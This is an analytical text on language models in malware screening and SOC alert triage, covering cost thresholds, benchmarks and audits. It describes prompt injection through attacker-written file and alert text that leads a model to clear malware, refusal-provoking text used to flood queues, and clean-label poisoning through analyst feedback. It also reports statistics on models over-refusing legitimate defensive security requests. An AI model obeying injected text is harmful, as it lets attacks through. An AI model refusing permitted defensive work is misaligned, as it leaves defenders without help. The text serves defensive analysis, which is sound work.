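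The harm an injection can do also depends on how the pipeline combines verdicts. If a "benign" verdict from the language model can cancel another detector's alert, a successful injection releases malware that the other detector had caught. If the model can only add alerts, injected text can't do this, for much the same reason that adding harmless features can't lower the score of a monotone detector. But the model then can't clear false alarms, which is one of the main reasons for using it. A compromise would be to let the model clear an alert only when something outside the file supports its explanation, such as a valid signature or a sandbox run that shows no suspicious behaviour. ESET likewise argues that no single language model should have sole authority to declare code safe.

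### Refusals and malformed answers

GuardBreaker would help an attacker only if the pipeline let a file through when the model refused to answer. A refusal contains no verdict, so software that blocks a file only when the model answers "malicious" may let it through. The same applies to answers that are cut off or in the wrong format.

Models also refuse legitimate requests when no attacker is involved. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 requests from a competition in which students defend computer systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of all requests and 34.3% of those about malware analysis. These figures count vague or evasive answers as refusals. Telling the models that the work was authorised seemed to increase refusals. They refused 21.8% of requests that included such a statement, but only 13.7% of the same requests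 when the researchers removed it. The three models date from 2024, so current rates may be quite different.

Language models still refuse some defensive requests, however. Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* describes how the AI platform Hugging Face investigated a break-in by an OpenAI model in July 2026. Its usual cloud model refused to help, and the company lost time switching to GLM-5.2, a less restricted model that it could run itself. *Sorry, I can't help with that* (Bianco, 2026) reports that Talos tested 66 combinations of models and reasoning settings and found that higher settings sometimes produced weaker or blocked answers.

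A pipeline should therefore treat a missing or unusable answer as unresolved and hold the file until something else has checked it. Cisco Talos suggests measuring how often models refuse and automatically sending refused requests to a less restricted model. That model may still believe false claims in the file, so a "benign" verdict from it deserves no more trust than one from the first model.

Having a person check every file the model refuses to analyse would be safer but would take a lot of time. If a company checked 10,000 files a day and the model refused 2% of them, analysts would have 200 extra files to examine each day. At the 2016 estimate of 80 samples per analyst a day, that would occupy two and a half people. Bianco also points out that waiting for a human gives the attacker more time. Attackers could also fill the queue by submitting harmless files containing text that provokes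 refusals. Automatically retrying each refused file with its comments removed would resolve many of these cases, and analysts could start with the files that still produced no answer or that another detector had flagged.

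## Dividing alert triage between models and human analysts

A person has to review any file that a language model refuses to classify. In a large organisation, that person usually works in a security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors its systems and investigates alerts. Detectors raise far more alerts than a SOC can investigate, so its first job is alert triage, which means deciding which alerts to close, investigate or escalate to more experienced staff. Models can now do much of this work, so SOCs have to choose which decisions to give them.

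### An alert's path through a SOC

One company sells a product called a "drop table", presumably a folding one. "Drop table" is also a database command that deletes data, so every sale sets off an alarm for a database attack. An analyst told this story to Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, a study that surveyed 20 security staff and interviewed 21 at seven SOCs, five of them in the UK. The alarm takes the usual route:

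1. An intrusion detector finds the words in network traffic and raises an alert.
2. The SOC's central software, a security information and event management system (SIEM), stores the alert alongside logs and may combine related alerts into one alarm.
3. A first-line analyst closes the alarm or escalates it.
4. Senior analysts investigate the escalated alarms. A SOC that works for other companies often just notifies the customer, who decides what to do.

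An analyst who knows what the customer sells can close this alarm in seconds. The detector can use only the words, and the SOC can't switch off the rule because it also catches real attacks.

The interviews contain several similar cases. One analyst investigated a burst of connections to an unfamiliar company, then learned that the customer had just bought it. Analysts at another SOC were puzzled by a network with no traffic on a Friday until someone remembered that the customer's country had a different working week. A third group eventually traced a flood of unusual network messages to a new security tool that colleagues had installed without telling anyone.

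In that last case, the analysts did not know either. A model could have much of the information that only analysts have now if somebody connected it to staff calendars, equipment lists and records of planned changes. Some of what analysts know is harder to pass on. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 SOC employees real alarms from their own workplace. The employees decided correctly in 83% of cases but could hardly ever give a correct justification. A SOC that wants to write its analysts' knowledge into a model's instructions may find that the analysts can't state it.

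### What "99% false positives" meant

The title of the 2022 study comes from a lead analyst who said in an interview, "We know 99% of the alarms we generate are false positives." That figure is one person's estimate, but *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) cites the study as empirical evidence of false-positive rates near 99%. Answers to the study's separate survey varied widely. One respondent reported one real threat in every 100 alerts investigated, which matches the 99%, but another reported 50 in every 200, which would make only 75% of alerts false.

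Alahmadi and colleagues asked analysts what they counted as a false positive and found that most were what one interviewee called "benign triggers", where the rule correctly matches what it was written to find but the activity is legitimate. For example, a rule that detects outdated versions of Java will fire constantly at a company that needs an old version to run its older software. A false alarm in the strict sense has no security event behind it.

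A better detector would raise fewer false alarms, but it would still flag an outdated version of Java, because that alert is accurate. Whether to ignore the alert depends on the company. A model trained on many companies' alerts can learn how such alerts are usually handled, but not which exceptions one customer has accepted.

### What analysts ask language models

Between May 2023 and March 2024, 45 analysts at the security company eSentire had access to GPT-4 at work. In *LLMs in the SOC*, Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025) classified the 3,090 queries the analysts sent. About 31% were about commands, mostly what a command found on a computer would do. Another 22% were requests for help with writing, such as rewording an incident report, and 11% were about code. Only about 4% were requests for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious.

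Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts want evidence and context and prefer to make the decision themselves. The study's percentages support that conclusion less strongly than they appear to, because GPT-4 had no access to the SOC's systems and company policy barred analysts from giving it confidential data. It could explain a command but could not look up who had run it or whether that person did so every week, so analysts had little reason to ask it for a verdict.

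The participants were also volunteers at a single company, and 34 of the 45 used the model only lightly. The study did not measure whether their decisions became faster or more accurate. In *AI cybersecurity study*, CSIRO, the Australian research agency behind the work, announces a follow-up with two years of data, but on the same model.

### Three ways to divide the work

A SOC can let the model decide every alert. This is the fastest arrangement and needs the fewest people, but if the model wrongly closes the alert for a real attack, nobody sees the attack.

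A security team can have the model advise while an analyst decides every case. The analyst can add local knowledge and catch the model's mistakes. The model's advice saves time on each alert, but analysts must still handle the same number of alerts.

Deferral is an intermediate arrangement in which the model closes the alerts it scores as almost certainly harmless, may act on some it scores as almost certainly attacks, and passes the rest to analysts. Most proposals for automated triage take this form. Its safety depends on where the SOC sets the cutoff for closing an alert.

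### The cost of closing an alert unread

The cutoff follows from two costs. Let p be the probability that an alert is a real attack, M the cost of missing one and c the cost of having an analyst review an alert. Closing the alert unread has an expected cost of pM. Reviewing it costs c, assuming for now that the analyst always gets it right. The SOC should therefore close the alert without review only if

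pM < c, or p < c / M

If a missed attack costs $50,000 and a review costs $20, the cutoff for review is an attack probability of 20 / 50,000 = 0.0004, or 0.04%. Closing an alert unread when it has a 1% chance of being an attack has an expected cost of $500.

If analysts recognise only a share h of the attacks they review, the expected loss after a review is p(1 − h)M. The SOC should then close the alert unread if pM < c + p(1 − h)M, which simplifies to p < c / (hM). With h at 0.90, the cutoff rises slightly to 0.044%.

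Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, use nearly the same rule. They count the cost of a review only when the alert turns out to be harmless, which gives a cutoff of c / (c + M). With a review cost of 1 and a missed-attack cost of 10, an alert needs a probability of at least 9.1% to reach an analyst. They report that showing analysts badly matched confidence scores greatly increases missed attacks, but they tested this in a simulation, without human analysts. The simulation represented an over-trusting analyst by a rule that escalates only alerts scored at 70% or more, which was bound to miss more attacks than the 50% threshold they compared it with. Their extra safeguard, which escalates any alert scored between 45% and 55%, never changes a decision, because the 9.1% cutoff already escalates those alerts.

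The choice of M strongly affects how many alerts the rule closes. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from one large SOC where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to true attacks. If M is $50,000, the average alert there has an expected loss of $5, so the rule would close every alert unread if the model could not tell them apart. The paper also cites an average data breach cost of $4.88 million. If M is set to that amount, the cutoff falls to about 0.0004%, and analysts would have to review almost everything.

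Neither number suits every alert. Most missed alerts do not end in a breach, and an attack often sets off several alerts, so missing one may only delay the attack's discovery. M should be the average extra loss from missing a given kind of alert. That loss is higher for an alert on a server that holds customers' records than for one on a lobby screen.

### Confident scores that are wrong

The rule also depends on p being accurate. About one in 2,500 of the alerts that a model scores at 0.04% should turn out to be an attack. A SOC can check this only on past alerts whose outcomes it knows.

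Drift makes probabilities learned from past alerts unreliable for future ones. Suppose a model gives each of 100,000 alerts a 0.01% probability of being an attack. The expected loss is $5 per alert, so the SOC closes them. Attackers then adopt a new tool, and the true share of attacks among such alerts rises to 0.1%. The expected loss is now $50 per alert and all of them should go to an analyst, but the model still scores them at 0.01%. One network detector that Zaro tested caught at least 99.9% of known attacks but no password guessing when its training data contained no examples of it.

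Poisoning can also lower alert scores, but more selectively. A backdoor lowers the score only when an alert contains the trigger, so the scores look accurate on all the alerts the SOC uses to check them.

In an evasion attack, the attacker targets the confidence cutoff. The fast version of Ponte and colleagues' antivirus system skipped its slowest test when an earlier model was confident, so attackers could get files past it by making that model confident the files were harmless. If a language model does the triage, attackers can also try prompt injection, because alerts contain attacker-written text such as file names and commands.

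Sending uncertain alerts to analysts helps when the model's errors have middling scores, but it misses an attack that the model scores as 0.001% likely to be malicious. A SOC therefore also needs some reviews that don't depend on the score, such as checking a random sample of closed alerts and every alert from its most important machines.

### Errors in human review

Human analysts miss attacks too, so more review can reduce detection. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi, September 2026) simulates this effect with three hypothetical AI-assisted detectors. Together they flag a share D = 0.984 of attacks and 0.143 of harmless events. Analysts review a randomly chosen share r of the flagged events, and the system acts automatically on the rest, for example by blocking a connection. Analysts confirm a share h = 0.90 of the attacks they review and wrongly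 confirm 0.05 of the harmless events.

Of all attacks, D(1 − r) are flagged and acted on without review, and Drh are flagged, reviewed and confirmed. Added together, these give

final detection = D(1 − r) + Drh = D(1 − r(1 − h))

With full review, r is 1 and detection is 0.984 × 0.90, or about 0.885. The same reasoning gives the false alarms that lead to action.

| Share of alerts reviewed | Attacks detected | Harmless events acted on |
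|---|---|---|
| 12% | 0.971 | 0.126 |
| 25% | 0.959 | 0.109 |
| 100% | 0.885 | 0.007 |

(The formula gives 0.972 for the first row, so the published figure may contain a rounding error.)

These figures come from a simulation with invented detectors, not from measurements in a SOC. Attacks make up 2% of events, so 1,000 events include 20 attacks and 980 harmless events. Per 1,000 events, moving from 12% to full review would result in about 1.7 more missed attacks and about 117 fewer wrongful actions. Many companies would accept the additional missed attacks if each wrongful action cut off an employee or a customer.

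Aljumaily and colleagues conclude that it is best for analysts to review some alerts but not all. Their equations do not support this, because both error rates change linearly with r, the share of alerts reviewed. If every error and every review carries a fixed penalty, the total penalty is always lowest when analysts review either no alerts or all of them. Reviewing only some could be best if analysts became less accurate as their workload grew, but the simulation keeps their accuracy constant.

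The fall in detection also depends on what happens to alerts that nobody reviews. Here the system acts on them, so review can only lower detection. If the SOC took no action on unreviewed alerts, as happens when a queue is too long, detection would be Drh, which rises from 0.106 at 12% review to about 0.885 at full review.

### ALERT-BENCH and the searches that found nothing

Whether a model can take over first-line triage depends partly on how well it investigates. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) introduces ALERT-BENCH, a test built by replaying four days of recorded activity from a network under attack. A language-model agent receives one alert, searches the SIEM for related records, and closes or escalates the alert. Of the 1,247 alerts in the test, 225 came from the attack.

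GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, was tested in five common setups. The simplest, which made up to three searches and then answered, did best but still wrongly closed 40.4% of the attack alerts. The worst wrongly closed 70.2%.

Many of the misses followed a search that returned nothing. One version closed 98.6% of attack alerts when it had found no records, and 30.3% when it had found at least one. A search for the wrong machine or the wrong hour also returns nothing, so an empty result is weak evidence that an alert is harmless. Asking the model to check its own answer made the results worse. One checking method corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 correct ones wrong, and another corrected 25 but made 132 wrong.

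Tsegai and colleagues then built AIDA, which splits the work among several agents. A Strategist requests searches and proposes a verdict, an Adversary challenges the verdict without seeing the Strategist's reasoning, and a Judge decides or asks for more evidence. The Judge can close an alert only if there is positive evidence that the alert is harmless or if the search was reasonably complete. AIDA closed only seven of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%) and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts.

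The debate between agents explains less of this improvement than the design suggests. The Judge correctly overturned 31 proposed verdicts, but all 31 were false alarms, so it corrected no missed attacks. In a smaller test on 300 alerts, the Strategist alone caught 92.6% of attacks, the same as the full system, while processing less than a fifth as much text. The team had adjusted the agents' instructions using 170 other alerts from the same recording, which may have improved the results.

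The test was also easier than it looks. Two detection rules about web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A program that escalated everything from those two rules and closed the rest would have an F1 score of 0.989, compared with 0.958 for AIDA. Nobody could have known in advance which rules to pick, and broken links on a busy website would also trigger these two. Another rule produced three attack alerts and 273 harmless ones. The three were probably the scans for open services, all of which AIDA missed. ALERT-BENCH therefore tests how agents search much more than whether they can recognise benign triggers.

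Tsegai and colleagues also tested AIDA on a second recording, where it caught 19 of 20 attack alerts. On the 300 alerts, results depended heavily on the model. One small open model matched GPT-4.1 with an F1 score of 0.952, while another of similar size scored 0.098. All these models are now old, so the 40.4% is a poor estimate of what current agents would miss.

### CORTEX and REFINE on real alerts

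CORTEX works on records of real investigations from company security operations centers. One agent decides which of seven procedures, such as the one for unusual logins, fits an alert. Other agents gather the evidence the procedure requires, and a final agent writes the report. If any procedure turns up cause for concern, the system escalates the alert.

CORTEX had an F1 score of 0.78 on alerts that needed action, compared with 0.66 for a single agent with the same tools. The reported false-positive rate fell from 24.9% to 14.2%. CORTEX took about two and a half minutes per alert instead of 45 seconds, and used nearly six times as much text.

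At a false-positive rate of 14.2%, a SOC with 10,000 harmless alerts a day would still have to review 1,420 of them. Missed attacks are harder to judge because Wei and colleagues list recall among their measures but omit it from their results table. They define the false-positive rate in terms of alerts that the system judged not to need action, which sounds more like a measure of misses. They also warn that unfamiliar data, prompt injection and incomplete search results could mislead the system.

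Chen, Long and Wang (2026), in *REFINE*, treat missed attacks as the main constraint. Their agent follows written instructions, which a second model rewrites based on the agent's mistakes on 100 past alerts. The system accepts instructions only if the agent misses no attacks among those 100 alerts when following them. If no instructions pass, every alert goes to an analyst. The researchers tested the system on four kinds of alert from a large company, with 150 later alerts of each kind. The table is calculated from their average accuracy and recall over three runs.

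| Kind of alert | Harmless alerts closed, past set | Harmless alerts closed, later set | Attacks missed, later set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing email | 56% | 34% | 0 of 66 |
| Suspicious program activity | 61% | 76% | About 12 of 60 |
| Possible password theft | 90% | 47% | 0 of 19 |
| Contact with an attacker's server | 99% | 98% | 0 of 5 |

Recall for suspicious programs was 100% on past alerts but later fell to 80.7%. A perfect score on past alerts was also weak evidence of how well the agent would detect password theft, because the set contained only eight such attacks. An agent that misses 30% of attacks still has about a 6% chance of catching eight in a row.

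Drift was less harmful for the password-theft alerts. Accuracy fell from 90.7% to 53.7%, entirely because the agent left more harmless alerts open. This gave analysts more work, but the agent missed no attacks. The company had installed new security software and other applications, and 87.7% of the later harmless alerts came from programs that were not in the past set. The agent closed 87.5% of the harmless alerts from familiar programs but only 47.4% of those from unfamiliar ones.

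### Overreliance and fatigue

When a model advises and an analyst decides, the analyst may start to accept the advice without checking it. Suppose analysts do this in 80% of the cases where the model calls an attack harmless. If they recognise 90% of attacks when they do check, they will catch only 0.20 × 0.90 = 18% of the attacks the model missed, and the company will be paying for human review that adds little protection.

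Singh and colleagues cite research on a partial remedy: showing the model's answer only after a delay. People then rely on the answer less, but they may also ignore good advice. Singh and colleagues recommend that tools show analysts evidence without a verdict during investigations. That probably helps, although a model that selects the evidence can still influence the decision.

Fatigue lowers h before any model is involved. According to Ndichu and colleagues, analysts who face a constant stream of worthless alerts begin to skim by severity, trust the tool's ratings too much and write rules that suppress whole categories. Managers can make this worse by judging analysts on how many cases they close, as some SOCs do, which rewards quick closure. Analysts at outside providers told Alahmadi and colleagues that they reported too much because they feared fines or looking incompetent.

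The retailer Target suffered one of the best-known failures of alert triage in 2013. Its new malware detector raised an alarm, and a team in Bangalore passed it to the main security operations center in Minneapolis, which took no action. The intruders stole customers' card data.

Deferral can reduce fatigue by removing the dullest alerts, but it makes the remaining work harder because every case that reaches a person is ambiguous. *Cry Wolf* (2020) describes an experiment on how the mix of alerts affects people. Its 51 participants each judged 50 alerts, of which half were false alarms for one group and 86% for the other. Most participants finished in about 16 minutes or less, so a test this short can't show how people perform hours into a night shift.

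### Analysts' verdicts as training data

Every alert an analyst closes or escalates can become a labelled example, which is cheaper than paying experts to label data separately. REFINE learns entirely from such decisions, so its perfect recall means that it escalated everything the analysts had escalated. If an analyst had wrongly closed an attack, REFINE would have learned to close similar ones, and the test would have counted those closures as correct.

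Automation also limits the training data, because analysts stop labelling any type of alert that the model closes by itself. If the SOC labels those alerts harmless because the model closed them, each retraining will reinforce the model's mistakes. The SOC should therefore spend part of a limited labelling budget on alerts the model has closed, as well as on those it had difficulty classifying.

An attacker inside the network could also exploit the feedback by repeatedly triggering alerts with harmless activity that resembles the first step of a planned attack. Analysts would correctly close these alerts, and the model would learn to close similar ones. This would work like a clean-label backdoor, because every label would be correct. Chen and colleagues assume that nobody tampers with the alerts or labels, so their results do not show how well REFINE would resist this attack.

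### Auditing closed alerts

The most direct way to find wrongly closed alerts is to have analysts re-examine a random sample. REFINE includes such checks and rewrites its instructions from recent alerts after a single missed attack.

Random audits can quickly reveal a high error rate, but confirming a low one takes many reviews. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.04% of closed alerts are attacks, a SOC would have to review about 7,500 of them and find none. At $20 per review, that would cost $150,000. At 100 reviews a day, it would take two and a half months, and drift may change the rate during that time. If the true rate were 1%, the same 100 daily reviews would probably turn up an attack on the first or second day.

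A SOC can find more errors for the same money by checking the closed alerts most likely to be wrong as well as a random sample. The ALERT-BENCH results suggest starting with alerts the model closed after its searches found nothing, and the REFINE results suggest starting with alerts from programs new to the model. The random sample is still necessary because only it gives an unbiased error rate, and because an attacker can't learn how to avoid it.

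Auditors who can see the model's verdict may simply agree with it, so the SOC should hide the verdict at first and mix in some known attacks. The known attacks also provide an estimate of h, which few SOCs otherwise have. Once the verdict is revealed, the auditor needs reasons that can be checked. *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (2026), a study of SOC reports, describes reports that dismiss an alert because the traffic was "confirmed to be used for business purposes", with no record of who confirmed it or how. An auditor has little way to check such a reason, whether a person or a model wrote it.

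### How much to automate

The first argument for giving models more autonomy is the volume of alerts. Some respondents to the 2022 survey worked in SOCs that received more than 100,000 alerts a day and had fewer than 20 analysts. If 20 analysts split 100,000 alerts, each would have less than six seconds per alert in an eight-hour shift. Software already decides which alerts analysts see, usually with fixed rules much cruder than a language model. An alert left unread is also closed in practice, without anyone having estimated its risk.

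Models are also faster and cheaper than human analysts. AIDA took about 13 seconds and cost about 11 cents per alert. Human analysts make mistakes too, as the 83% in Moosmann and colleagues' study and the events at Target show.

The argument for leaving decisions to humans rests partly on local knowledge that logs don't contain, and partly on the kind of mistakes that models make. A single model tends to make the same mistake on every similar alert, and an attacker who finds that mistake can exploit it until somebody notices. Analysts have different habits, so an attack that fools one may not fool another. Staff also seem to agree that people should decide. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) reviews earlier studies and finds that practitioners consistently see AI as an aid, not a replacement. This is good evidence of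 what practitioners will accept, but it doesn't show which arrangement catches more attacks.

Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 87 core studies of automated alert screening and found that only a small number had tested their methods in working security operations centers. Most relied on public datasets or simulations.

A SOC can use different arrangements for closing alerts and acting on them, because mistakes in each have different consequences. The SOC can reopen a wrongly closed alert if it keeps the records, but blocking the wrong server stops people's work at once. Alahmadi and colleagues say most SOCs avoid automatic actions for fear of disrupting the business. Target's staff showed similar caution when they switched off their detector's ability to delete malicious files automatically, but leaving it on might have stopped the theft.

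How much autonomy the agent should have also depends on the type of alert. In REFINE's results, automatic closure looks most attractive for alerts about contact with attackers' servers, where the agent closed 98% of harmless alerts and missed no attacks. However, the later set contained only five such attacks, and an agent that misses a third of them on average would still catch all five about 13% of the time. A SOC could reasonably let the agent close these alerts while auditing many of them, then reduce the audits if the agent keeps catching attacks as more arrive.
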